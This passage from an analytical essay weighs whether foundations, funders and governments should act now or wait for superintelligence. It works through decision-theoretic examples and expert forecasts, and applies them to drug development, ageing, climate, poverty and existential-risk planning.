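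A very capable collective needs no breakthrough beyond cheap human-level AI, so it could arrive much earlier than a strong superintelligence, but its owners would have to pay to run every member. If the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a run with 10,000 agents would take nearly seven years to become as cheap as a run with one agent is now. The foundation that wants perennial wheat could use such a group to read every paper on wheat genetics and compare millions of possible crosses. It should not plan on getting an idea that no good breeder would have, or on needing fewer growing seasons than the best existing methods require.

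The foundation can also test part of this before it commits money. It could give the same piece of the real work to one agent and to ten different agents, then let the single agent continue for ten times as long. If the single agent catches up, a larger team would save time but would not produce better wheat.

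## How to choose plans while the answer is unknown

The foundation can test how much a team of AI agents helps its wheat programme, but it can't test whether strong superintelligence will arrive in time to take over the programme. Without that answer, it has to choose between starting now and waiting. Even a rough probability can settle the choice if the foundation knows how high the probability would have to be to justify waiting.

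### A worked example

Suppose a problem does one unit of harm a year. Acting now costs one unit and ends the problem in year 20. Waiting costs nothing, and the problem ends in year 12 if strong superintelligence comes in time and can solve the problem, or in year 30 if not. Let p be the probability that it ends in year 12 if we wait.

Assume first that acting now forfeits the help of superintelligence, perhaps because the foundation spends its whole endowment on breeding and could not pay for the AI later. The expected losses are:

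acting now = 1 + 20 = 21

waiting = 12p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 18p

These are equal when p is 0.5, so waiting is better above that probability and acting is better below it.

Now assume that someone who acts can still use superintelligence if it comes. Acting then ends the problem in year 12 or year 20, and its expected loss is:

acting now = 1 + 12p + 20(1 − p) = 21 − 8p

Waiting is now better only if p is above 0.9, because it risks nine units to gain one. If superintelligence comes, both plans end the problem in year 12, and the person who waited has saved one unit. If it doesn't come, that person suffers ten extra years of harm and is nine units worse off overall.

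Here p depends on all four questions about feasibility, so a trustee who is 95 per cent sure that such a mind can exist may still put p at only 19 per cent. Under either assumption, waiting would be better if p were 95 per cent, but acting now is better by more than five units if p is 19 per cent.

### Adding a middle outcome

Now suppose there is also a middle outcome, in which substantially higher intelligence ends the problem in year 22 for those who waited and in year 16 for those who acted and kept the option of using that intelligence. The table gives the total loss in each case, including the cost of acting.

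| Plan | Strong superintelligence | Substantially higher intelligence | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 12 | 22 | 30 |
| Act now and keep later help | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| Act now and forfeit later help | 21 | 21 | 21 |

If q is the probability of the middle outcome, and acting keeps later help, waiting is better when:

10p + 4q > 9

With q at 0.1, the threshold for p falls from 0.9 to 0.86. It never falls below about 0.83, even if some gain in intelligence is certain. The middle outcome therefore adds little to the case for waiting, but it can weaken that case a lot if its probability is taken from strong superintelligence. Someone who gives strong superintelligence a probability of 0.95 should wait. If they move 0.35 of that to the middle outcome, acting becomes the better choice, with an expected loss of 14.8 compared with 16.4 for waiting.

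The result is very different if acting now forfeits all later help. In that case, if the middle outcome occurs, those who waited lose only one unit more than those who acted. If some gain in intelligence is certain, waiting is better whenever p is above 0.1. So even for people who agree that intelligence will rise, the threshold can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.83, depending on whether acting now rules out later help. A planner can often check this in a contract or a budget, which is much easier than forecasting AI.

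### When early work pays and when to find out first

Superintelligence makes early work obsolete in the example, but this wastes only one unit. If acting early took five units instead, without giving up later help, the threshold in the two-outcome version would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. The best work to postpone is therefore expensive work that a superintelligence would redo. For example, a foundation might reasonably put off writing its own software for predicting which crosses will succeed.

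Other early work becomes more valuable if superintelligence comes. Ten years of records of which wheat plants survive the winter would help any breeder, because nobody can get those records faster by thinking. If such work let a superintelligence finish in year 10 instead of year 12, the loss in that world would be 11 units with acting and 12 with waiting. Acting would then be better whatever the value of p.

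A planner can also try to learn the answer before choosing. Suppose p is 0.5 and the planner could find out for free whether superintelligence will come. The planner would wait if the answer was yes and act if it was no, for an expected loss of 16.5 units. Without this knowledge, the best choice has an expected loss of 21 units when acting forfeits later help, so knowing the answer reduces the expected loss by 4.5 units. The reduction is only half a unit when acting keeps later help, because the best choice without the knowledge then has an expected loss of 17.

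Finding out usually takes time, though. If each year of study delays the start of the work by a year, up to nine years of study would be worthwhile in the first case, but no more than one in the second. A study that can't change the decision is worth nothing to the planner. For example, if the threshold is 0.9, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 makes no difference to the decision.

### What probabilities experts give

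Most expert surveys ask about human-level AI, and some ask only about a particular way of building it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 AI researchers for a March 2025 report. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), 76 per cent of them thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. A researcher could give that answer and still be certain that some other approach will lead to strong superintelligence.

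Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Just over half thought that AI at the level of a well-trained human needs a fundamental discovery, but only 3.9 per cent thought that nobody can build it.

AI Impacts, which runs the largest series of surveys, asks researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a higher standard than matching a typical person at most mental tasks, but it doesn't require the AI to be far better than anyone. In the latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching it by 2042. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the corresponding dates as 2061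 in the 2016 round, 2059 in the 2022 round and 2047 in the 2023 round.

When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. The two answers are hard to reconcile because occupations consist of tasks. Only about 10 per cent of the invited researchers replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

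*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions another possible bias, that forecasters tend to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The evidence for this is limited. The AI Impacts series doesn't fit it well, because the predicted wait shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, though the 2024 figure is itself within that range.

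The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, begun in April 2026, of a panel of experts and superforecasters, who are people with very good forecasting records. One question was how long METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year, measured on tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time rather than half. The question is about work people already do, so the answers are not evidence about whether a mind far above the human level is feasible.

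They do suggest that the panel may be too cautious about the pace. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, already within the range of the median forecasts with more than seven months of the year left.

AI Impacts' earlier *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* comes closest to asking whether strong superintelligence is feasible. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. The time limit makes this figure too low as an estimate of feasibility, because some researchers may expect such machines to take 50 years. But the wording may make it too high, because a machine could be vastly better than any one professional through speed and low cost without surpassing a large group of experts. The figure also assumes that high-level machine intelligence has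 been achieved, so it is not the overall chance that machines will become vastly better than humans.

Researchers in the Cybernews poll answered a separate question about artificial superintelligence, meaning a system considerably better than the best experts in a wide range of fields. About a fifth expected it in six to ten years, and an eighth thought it might take more than 25. Another 5.9 per cent thought it already existed, which suggests that some researchers had a much lower standard in mind than Genewein and colleagues do. None of these questions covers whether a mind could surpass large groups of experts at nearly everything, however long it took to build.

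A planner can still use the latest AI Impacts survey to set a rough upper limit on p. The survey puts the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 50 per cent by 2042, so if year 12 in the example is 2038, the chance by then is below 50 per cent. Strong superintelligence will probably come later than high-level machine intelligence, although it could come first if machines are slow to master physical work. On that forecast, p is below 0.5, and acting now is better whether or not it forfeits later help.

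Other forecasters expect much faster progress. The AI Futures Project called its November 2026 forecast *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as divided on whether such an explosion is possible. Someone who trusts the faster forecasts might put p at 0.7. At that value, waiting is better if acting now would forfeit later help, and acting now is better if it wouldn't. The disagreement about dates therefore matters to a plan like this one only in the first case.

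### Should planners concentrate on worlds with superintelligence?

Some people who work on AI risk think that the probability is almost beside the point. Strong superintelligence could decide the whole future, so they would plan mainly for worlds that contain it even if those worlds are unlikely. The reasoning multiplies three numbers:

value of preparing for a world = probability of that world × what is at stake there × how much the work raises the chance of success

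Suppose fast progress to superintelligence has a probability of 10 per cent, and a hundred times as much is at stake as with slow progress. If a year of work helps equally in either case, preparing for fast progress is worth about 11 times as much as preparing for slow progress.

In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Magnus Vinding questions the second and third numbers. He argues that the stakes may be just as high in a slow world, because one set of values could still come to govern the future permanently. Work may also be more likely to succeed, and less likely to do accidental harm, when AI develops gradually. If work in the slow world were 20 times as effective, preparing for it would be worth nearly twice as much as preparing for the fast world, even if the stakes were a hundredth as high. Vinding claims only that it isn't obvious that fast worlds deserve the focus, not that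 slow ones do.

He makes a similar point about worlds where a single AI system gains most of the power. Influencing that system could have enormous effects, but somebody would have to identify it in advance and could easily pick the wrong one. He recommends building resources that people can redirect later, such as money, and improving the institutions and values that will influence many AI systems at once.

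Vinding's objection is good because people usually estimate the stakes and the probability with some care, then assume that their work would help. But it doesn't establish that planners should favour slow worlds. A slow world gives many more people time to work on the problem, so one extra person may add less there. Planners have to estimate the effectiveness of each project separately, and nobody has a reliable way to do that for events decades away.

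For ordinary problems, the argument from stakes can favor planning for a world without superintelligence. The foundation's choice matters most in that world, because acting now prevents ten years of harm. If superintelligence does come, the wheat problem ends in year 12 or soon after, so the choice makes little difference. A charity that works on wheat should therefore plan mainly for the world without superintelligence, while a group that works on AI safeguards may have reason to plan mainly for the world with it.

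### Plans that work in either world

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against choosing AI policy by multiplying probabilities by stakes. Car insurers can count past accidents and poker players can calculate exact odds, but forecasters of AI risk can do neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. It is also unclear whether some policies would reduce or increase the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

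But every planner has to assume something about the probability. Anyone who acts now, when acting forfeits later help, is behaving as if p were below 50 per cent. Planners often don't need a precise estimate, though. If forecasts range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, all of them are below that threshold. The objection is much stronger when a small probability is enough to justify action. A safeguard that costs one unit and would prevent a loss of 100 units is worthwhile if p is above 1 per cent, and the same forecasts fall on both sides of that threshold.

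A robust plan does acceptably well whether or not strong superintelligence arrives. In the example, acting now while keeping later help available is robust, because it does one unit worse than the best plan if superintelligence comes and is the best plan if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor list policies that they think would help in any future, including early warning systems, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. Such policies are the easiest to defend, but they may not be enough for the worst cases.

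Hedging means splitting effort between plans that suit different worlds. Suppose acting now forfeits later help and p is 0.5, so that acting and waiting each have an expected loss of 21 units. The foundation could spend half a unit on a smaller breeding programme and keep the rest of its money for AI. If the programme tries the most promising crosses first, it might still end the problem in year 22 without superintelligence, and the saved money might buy enough help to end it in year 14 with superintelligence. The expected loss would then be 18.5 units, lower than for either plan alone.

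But a hedge can also give both projects too little money to work well, whether or not superintelligence is feasible. If breeding needs a minimum number of fields and the AI company has a minimum fee, splitting the money in half might not end the problem until year 29 without superintelligence, or year 19 with it. The expected loss would then be 24.5, worse than picking one of the two plans at random. Splitting the money works when the first part of each budget produces most of the benefit, but not when a project achieves little until it is nearly complete.

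Measures that prepare for different answers can also work against each other. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes compromise on AI policy unlikely to succeed. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market and leave many users exposed to the same faults. Releasing AI models openly would spread power and expertise, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. A weak restriction might still concentrate the market and expose users to shared faults, without containing a superintelligence.

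Sometimes it is better to prepare an option without using it yet. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 20 other researchers call the evidence for such an explosion preliminary but urge governments to prepare for one. They recommend making companies report how much of their research AI does, developing ways to slow an explosion down and drawing up emergency plans. The ways to slow it down could include a means of stopping particular AI research tasks in data centres, as Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) explains. A government that developed this but never used it would mainly lose the money spent on development, though somebody could also misuse it to shut down other people's computers.

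An option like this is useful only if its owner notices when to use it. In July 2025 Brookings argued that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, partly because no evidence suggested that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary technician. By August 2026 Anthropic was reporting that AI did 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision. The figure is the company's own, and urgent risks may still deserve most of the attention. But a government that had based its priorities on the Brookings assessment would have had good reason to review them 13 months later.

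Planners can decide in advance what would make them change their plans. The foundation might start its slow crosses now, reserve enough money to pay for AI later, and agree to review the programme if an AI system chooses better crosses than the foundation's breeders two years in a row.

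## Plans for disease, ageing, climate and poverty

People who want to build superintelligence often justify it by the problems it would solve, usually disease and climate change. In a 2024 essay that PC Gamer quotes, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that "astounding triumphs" such as "fixing the climate" would eventually become commonplace. In a post about building more data centres, Altman (2025) wrote, "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." Dario Amodei expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Global Policy Journal's *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity* adds the eradication of poverty to the list.

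An interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy and still keep to its climate goals. According to ITPro, he said that the world will miss those goals anyway because it is "not organized" to meet them, and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

Most of these hopes don't clearly require strong superintelligence. Amodei's forecast relies on millions of fast AI geniuses, which together form a very capable collective. Ten gigawatts of today's chips could match perhaps a hundred million brains, so Altman's remark about cancer could also describe an enormous workforce. Another use he suggests for the same computers, tutoring every student on Earth, needs only a good teacher. Fixing the climate is harder to classify because he doesn't explain how AI would do it. In another 2025 post he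 wrote that abundant intelligence and energy could in theory give people anything else, but he added "good governance" in brackets as a further condition, and governance is much of the problem with climate change.

### New drugs and the trials they have to pass

To develop a drug, researchers look for a target, usually a protein that helps cause the disease, and a molecule that acts on it. They test promising molecules in the laboratory and in animals, then in people. Phase 1 trials check safety in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, often in a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

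A typical drug might need five years of laboratory and animal work, one year for phase 1, two for phase 2, three for phase 3 and one for the regulator's review. If AI cut the first five years to six months, the total would fall from 12 years to seven and a half. Choosing better drugs to test could matter more. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and if AI raised the success rate from 10 to 30 per cent, the same number of trials would produce three times as many medicines.

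There is some evidence that AI helps researchers choose better drugs, mostly from early trials. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 per cent of drugs discovered with AI passed phase 1 trials, well above the industry's average. Of the few tested in phase 2, only about 40 per cent passed, which is close to the average. This difference makes sense because phase 1 depends largely on the chemistry of the molecule, which AI can help to design, while phase 2 depends on whether the drug's target matters in the disease, which researchers often learn only by treating patients.

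Insilico Medicine used AI to find the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but the trial was too small and too short to show that the drug helps patients live longer. In December 2025, the drug company Takeda reported success in two phase 3 trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists found with the help of computer simulation and machine learning.

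Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so it takes many patients to detect any benefit. A common rule of thumb supports him:

patients needed in each group ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the size of the drug's effect in standard deviations. A trial of a drug with an effect of 0.1 needs about 1,600 patients in each group, while a trial of one with an effect of 0.5 needs only 64. But a powerful drug can still have rare side effects. If one patient in 10,000 has a dangerous reaction, researchers must treat about 30,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

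Amodei also points to the first Covid vaccines, which reached patients in under a year. Much of that speed came from money and organisation. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies ran testing stages in parallel instead of in the usual sequence. The virus was also so common that the trials quickly had enough infections to compare.

If human trials and review still take seven years, at most one full round can finish within five to ten years. Amodei's forecast is therefore most plausible for treatments that AI could design in parallel from existing knowledge, and less plausible for those that depend on results from earlier trials, unless trials become much faster.

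A health funder who expects only substantially higher intelligence should still expect many more candidate drugs. These would need the same hospitals, patients and trial staff, so trial capacity would become more valuable. The funder might do more good by moving money from the search for molecules to a permanent network of trial sites, which would be just as useful to a superintelligence.

### Ageing and the best time to launch

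Ageing is the hardest condition to test treatments for, because confirming that a treated 50-year-old lives to 120 takes 70 years. Amodei thinks human lifespan could double, and hopes for reliable biomarkers, measurements that show how fast a body is ageing. An intelligent system might find good candidates quickly, but researchers would still need to check that people whose biomarkers improve live longer.

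Whether anyone can treat ageing largely decides the result of a well-known argument for building superintelligence fairly soon. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it with risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence isn't safe either. He considers only the interests of people who are alive now, and starts with a choice between launching at once and never launching. Launching raises life expectancy if:

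(1 − chance that AI kills everyone) × years of life after success > years of life without it

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes, everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and have a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 97.1 per cent. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, that chance would have to be below 33.3 per cent.

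His next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the danger. People keep dying during the wait, so at some point another year costs more life than it saves. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The table assumes the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, so r is about 0.105. The first row and the 33.3 per cent are Bostrom's results, and the other figures come from putting smaller medical gains into his formulas.

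| Life expectancy after success | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 100 years | 60% | 5.2 years | 13.9 years |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| 42 years | 4.8% | 29.3 years | 38.0 years |

So the recommendation to hurry depends heavily on very large medical gains. On these figures, someone who thinks AI will add only two years to the average life has almost no reason to accept a serious risk of extinction.

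Slow trials of treatments for ageing would lower the highest acceptable risk only slightly. If a superintelligence worked but its treatments took 15 years to reach people, about 31 per cent of people would die before then, at the death rate Bostrom assumes. The highest acceptable risk would still fall only from 97.1 to 95.9 per cent, because the survivors would gain so much.

The model also depends on the gains coming only from superintelligence. If ordinary research and expert-level AI could add the same 20 years, launching would gain nothing, so no extra risk would be worth taking. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch, because most people could expect to still be alive then. He doubts that AI just below human level would lower death rates quickly, since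 new treatments need long trials and then more time to spread around the world.

Other assumptions change the timing too. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. But if people also value each future year 3 per cent less than the year before, the best wait is 29 years. In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once researchers can study the actual system, so Bostrom favours moving quickly to the point where a system is ready, then pausing for months or a few years before full release. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

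The mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds the support for speed in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should generally prefer an earlier launch, but Haggstrom, who is 58, fears that the race to superintelligence could kill him before he is 65.

Another objection is that an average doesn't show who lives and who dies. By the first formula, a treatment certain to kill 96 of every 100 people and give the other four 1,400 years each would be an improvement, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56, yet few people would call it good medicine. Bostrom presents the formula as only a first step, and in a later model each extra year counts for less the longer a life already is. Many of the best waits are longer under that model, though usually not by much. None of his models counts the future generations who would never exist if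 humanity went extinct.

### Climate change and Schmidt's bet

If Schmidt is right that the world will miss its climate goals because it isn't organised to meet them, the obstacle is mainly political. James Temple (2024) makes a similar point about Altman's essay, arguing that nobody can promise that AI will fix the climate and that technological breakthroughs cannot do it alone.

But better technology can change politics. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 per cent during the 2010s, and governments that would not have paid extra for clean power began to buy it because it was cheap. AI could plausibly lower the price of batteries or low-carbon cement in the same way, and systems at the level of a good materials scientist might be enough to do it.

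Construction is much harder to speed up by thinking. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle power station in the US state of Georgia each took more than ten years to build, although engineers had understood the physics for decades. New power lines need permits and the consent of landowners. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft, AMD and others urged US senators to speed up permits so that AI's demand for energy would not strain the electricity grid.

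Cutting emissions early is still valuable even if a superintelligence arrives later, because carbon dioxide builds up in the air. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, so ten more years at this rate would add 400 billion tonnes and warm the planet by nearly 0.2 °C. A superintelligence could later remove the gas, but even a perfect process would need about 120 kilowatt-hours to separate each tonne from the air. For 400 billion tonnes, that is about one and a half times the electricity the world now generates in a year. Crushed rock can absorb carbon dioxide without this separation step, but absorbing that much would require digging up and grinding hundreds of billions of tonnes of rock.

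AI adds to emissions. Elsayed-Ali (2025) contrasts the optimism of Altman and Schmidt with the emissions of Google and Microsoft, which have risen by 48 and about 29 per cent respectively. In *Artificial Intelligence Won’t Solve Climate Change*, the energy modeller Samuel Dotson (2026) warns that consumers may end up paying for the infrastructure that data centres need. MIT Sloan and the organisation Climate Interactive have added AI to En-ROADS, a publicly available climate simulator. Their model includes AI's energy use, its effects on the wider economy and the breakthroughs it might bring. The researchers conclude that unmanaged growth of AI is making the climate crisis worse, and one of them, John Sterman, says AI needs to come with sound policies.

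Whether Schmidt's bet is reasonable depends on what people give up for it. Suppose AI raises world emissions by 1 per cent for ten years, adding a tenth of one year's emissions. If AI then found a way to cut emissions by 10 per cent for 20 years, it would save two years' worth. On these invented figures, the bet breaks even at a 5 per cent chance of success. But if governments, relying on AI, also cancelled policies that would have cut emissions by 20 per cent over the same ten years, that would add another two years' worth. Total emissions would then rise even if AI were certain to succeed.

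Schmidt was talking about the first bet and did not propose cancelling climate policy, but his remark that the goals are lost anyway could encourage people to make the second bet. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, notes that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies, which is a good reason to examine the bet carefully but doesn't show that the bet is bad. Schmidt admitted in July 2025, as Fortune reports, that "we certainly don't know what superintelligence will bring".

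### Should anyone run serious risks for such a system?

The most direct reply to these hopes is *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for an AI ethics collection edited by Flöther, Fay and Hoffmann (2026). It argues that we have no good reason to expect a superintelligence able to solve major human problems soon enough to justify serious risks now. Its main example is the proposal to accelerate AI and accept more climate damage in the hope that AI will later repair it.

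The chapter starts from the variety of animal minds, as Kevin Kelly does, and concludes that "more intelligence" doesn't guarantee more success at a particular task. A plan to reduce poverty, for example, should therefore specify which abilities a superintelligence would need and explain how they would help, which enthusiasts rarely do.

The chapter then presents a dilemma about which kind of mind to build. A mind with the greatest possible ability of every kind might solve any problem that has a solution, but nobody knows how to build one. It would also need so much computing power and time that its answer on climate change might come too late. A more limited mind is a more realistic goal, but its makers might leave out the ability needed to solve the problem.

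This dilemma is weaker than it looks, because hardly any plan needs the most capable mind possible. AI developers also don't have to decide in advance which abilities a scientific breakthrough will require. They can build a broadly capable system and see what it can do, as they do now.

The chapter's point about coordination is much stronger. Climate change and poverty persist partly because solving them would require many people and governments to act against their own short-term interests. A solution has to be effective, affordable, fast enough and morally acceptable to the people it affects. There may be no such solution, however intelligent the mind looking for it. For instance, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could probably cool the planet for far less money than replacing its power stations. Scientists proposed this decades ago, but governments still don't agree on whether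 anyone should do it, who would control it or who would pay for the harm.

The conclusion goes too far in places. It says we must assume that failure is much more likely than success unless there is extraordinary evidence otherwise. But a lack of evidence is a reason to be unsure, and a small chance of success can justify a small sacrifice. The chapter also lists human extinction among the possible consequences of making climate change worse for AI. Data centres of every kind used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, so the extra warming from AI alone is likely to be modest. The chapter is most convincing against people who would give up on emissions cuts or other proven measures because they expect a superintelligence to make up for the lost progress.

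### Poverty, delivery and what funders can do now

Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the world did not get rid of the disease until 1980. Better science helped, for example by producing a freeze-dried vaccine that survived in hot countries. The last stage also took thousands of health workers who travelled to villages, found cases and vaccinated the people around them.

Much of the work against poverty is like that last stage. Charities already know that bed nets prevent malaria and that cash helps poor families. Suppose a net costs $5 to provide, of which 50 cents pays for planning and the rest for the net, transport and staff. Free expert advice on planning would save at most a tenth of the cost. Funding can also stop for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In 2025 the US government cancelled most programmes run by USAID, its main aid agency, and then closed the agency.

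Amodei is less confident about economic growth in poor countries than about biology. He hopes AI could help governments make better economic decisions, but recognises that corruption and other human obstacles may get in the way.

Cheap expert work could change a lot even without strong superintelligence. Altman reports that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, medical advice that costs $1 today would cost a tenth of a cent in three years. A nurse in a rural clinic could then get good specialist advice about every patient, and a farmer could get an agronomist's advice about a diseased crop. A funder who expects this should spend less on training materials and routine analysis, and more on what the advice depends on, such as phones, electricity, medicines and people who can carry out the treatment.

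Global health funders can't postpone most of their benefits. A child who dies of malaria in 2027 gains nothing from a cure in 2040, so a funder who expects a cure still has good reason to buy nets now. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that his foundation would spend about $200 billion over 20 years and close at the end of 2045. This gets help to people sooner, but if a superintelligence arrived after 2045, the foundation would have no money left to apply the superintelligence's discoveries.

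For animal welfare funders, the answer varies more from project to project. A campaign that gets hens out of cages within three years helps those hens whatever happens to AI later. A 20-year research programme to make cultured meat cheaper is more exposed, because AI may do the same research faster and at far lower cost. Companies would still have to build factories, regulators would have to approve the meat and people would have to want to eat it. A funder who expects only expert-level AI could postpone some of the laboratory work and start those steps now.

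## Plans for existential risks and the long-term future

Existential risks threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. A superintelligence can help people with these risks only if it arrives before such a catastrophe, whereas someone who funds bed nets can use its discoveries whenever they come. According to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, if a superintelligence turned out well, risks from nature such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics "would be virtually eliminated". Bostrom also expected it to reduce many of the dangers that people create for themselves.

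If he is right, the order in which technologies arrive affects humanity's chance of survival. Suppose superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity when it arrives, and advanced nanotechnology a 5 per cent chance. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and makes nanotechnology safe, the chance is 90 per cent. But if rushing to build superintelligence first raised its risk from 10 to 15 per cent, the chance would be 85 per cent, slightly lower than if nanotechnology came first.

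### State risks and step risks

Bostrom separates state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time people are exposed to it, so a family that lives beside a volcano for 40 years faces about twice the danger of one that leaves after 20. A step risk comes once, at a transition, like the risk of surgery. Nuclear war and asteroids are state risks, while building the first superintelligence is mostly a step risk.

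Waiting adds to the state risks but may reduce the step risk, if people use the time to prepare. Suppose that building superintelligence now has a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation, and that safety research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk each year. If all other dangers together have a 0.2 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, humanity is most likely to survive if it waits 19 years. If that chance is only 0.01 per cent, the best wait is 77 years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project proposed a delay of this sort in July 2026, which would put off superintelligence until 2040.

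According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom considers faster progress in computer hardware probably bad, in large part because he thinks the state risks are low compared with the step risk from AI. The guide also presents a counter-argument from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars, but nobody has seen any sign of another civilisation, so something seems to stop nearly all civilisations from spreading through space. If that obstacle is still ahead of us, it probably isn't a runaway AI, because such an AI would itself spread visibly. We should then worry more about dangers that come before superintelligence.

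This is weak evidence, because we may already have passed the obstacle. For example, life may almost never begin. A commenter on the guide points out that an AI could also destroy its makers and then never spread into space.

### The time of perils

Toby Ord put existential risk at one in six by 2100, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median 19 per cent chance of human extinction by then. Longtermists, who think that the most important effects of our actions are those on the far future, often conclude that reducing such risks is astronomically important. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that high risk weakens their case.

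He starts with a simple model of Ord's in which every century is equally valuable and has the same risk r of extinction:

expected number of further centuries = (1 − r) / r

At a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, the chance of surviving one century is 0.8, the chance of surviving two is 0.64, and so on. Over all future centuries, these chances add up to 4. At a risk of 0.1 per cent per century, they add up to 999.

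If people could remove all risk for one century, after which it returned to its old level, the expected number of centuries would rise from 4 to 5 in the dangerous world and from 999 to 1,000 in the safe one, a gain of one century in both. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains a tenth of a century. That is still a large benefit, but a project that cuts the risk by a trillionth gains only a trillionth of a century, and *High risk, low reward* suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

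Longer-lasting protection helps, but not enough to change the conclusion. If people could cut the risk from 20 per cent to 2 per cent in every future century, the expected number of centuries would rise from 4 to 49. The longtermist case is stronger if later centuries are more valuable than this one. If their value grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 times as much as the present century when the risk is 0.2 per cent a century. When the risk is 20 per cent, it is worth only 4.5 times as much, because humanity probably won't survive long enough to reach the most valuable centuries.

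Longtermists who think the risk is high can avoid this result with the time-of-perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value. It assumes that the risk is 20 per cent a century until the peril ends and that every century has the same value. The figures in the one-century column come from applying Thorstad's formula to a case he doesn't tabulate.

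| Risk per century afterwards | Peril lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk this century is worth much more if the period of high risk is short and the world afterwards is very safe. If the period of high risk lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not reach the safe period, whatever people do this century.

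### Whether superintelligence could end the peril

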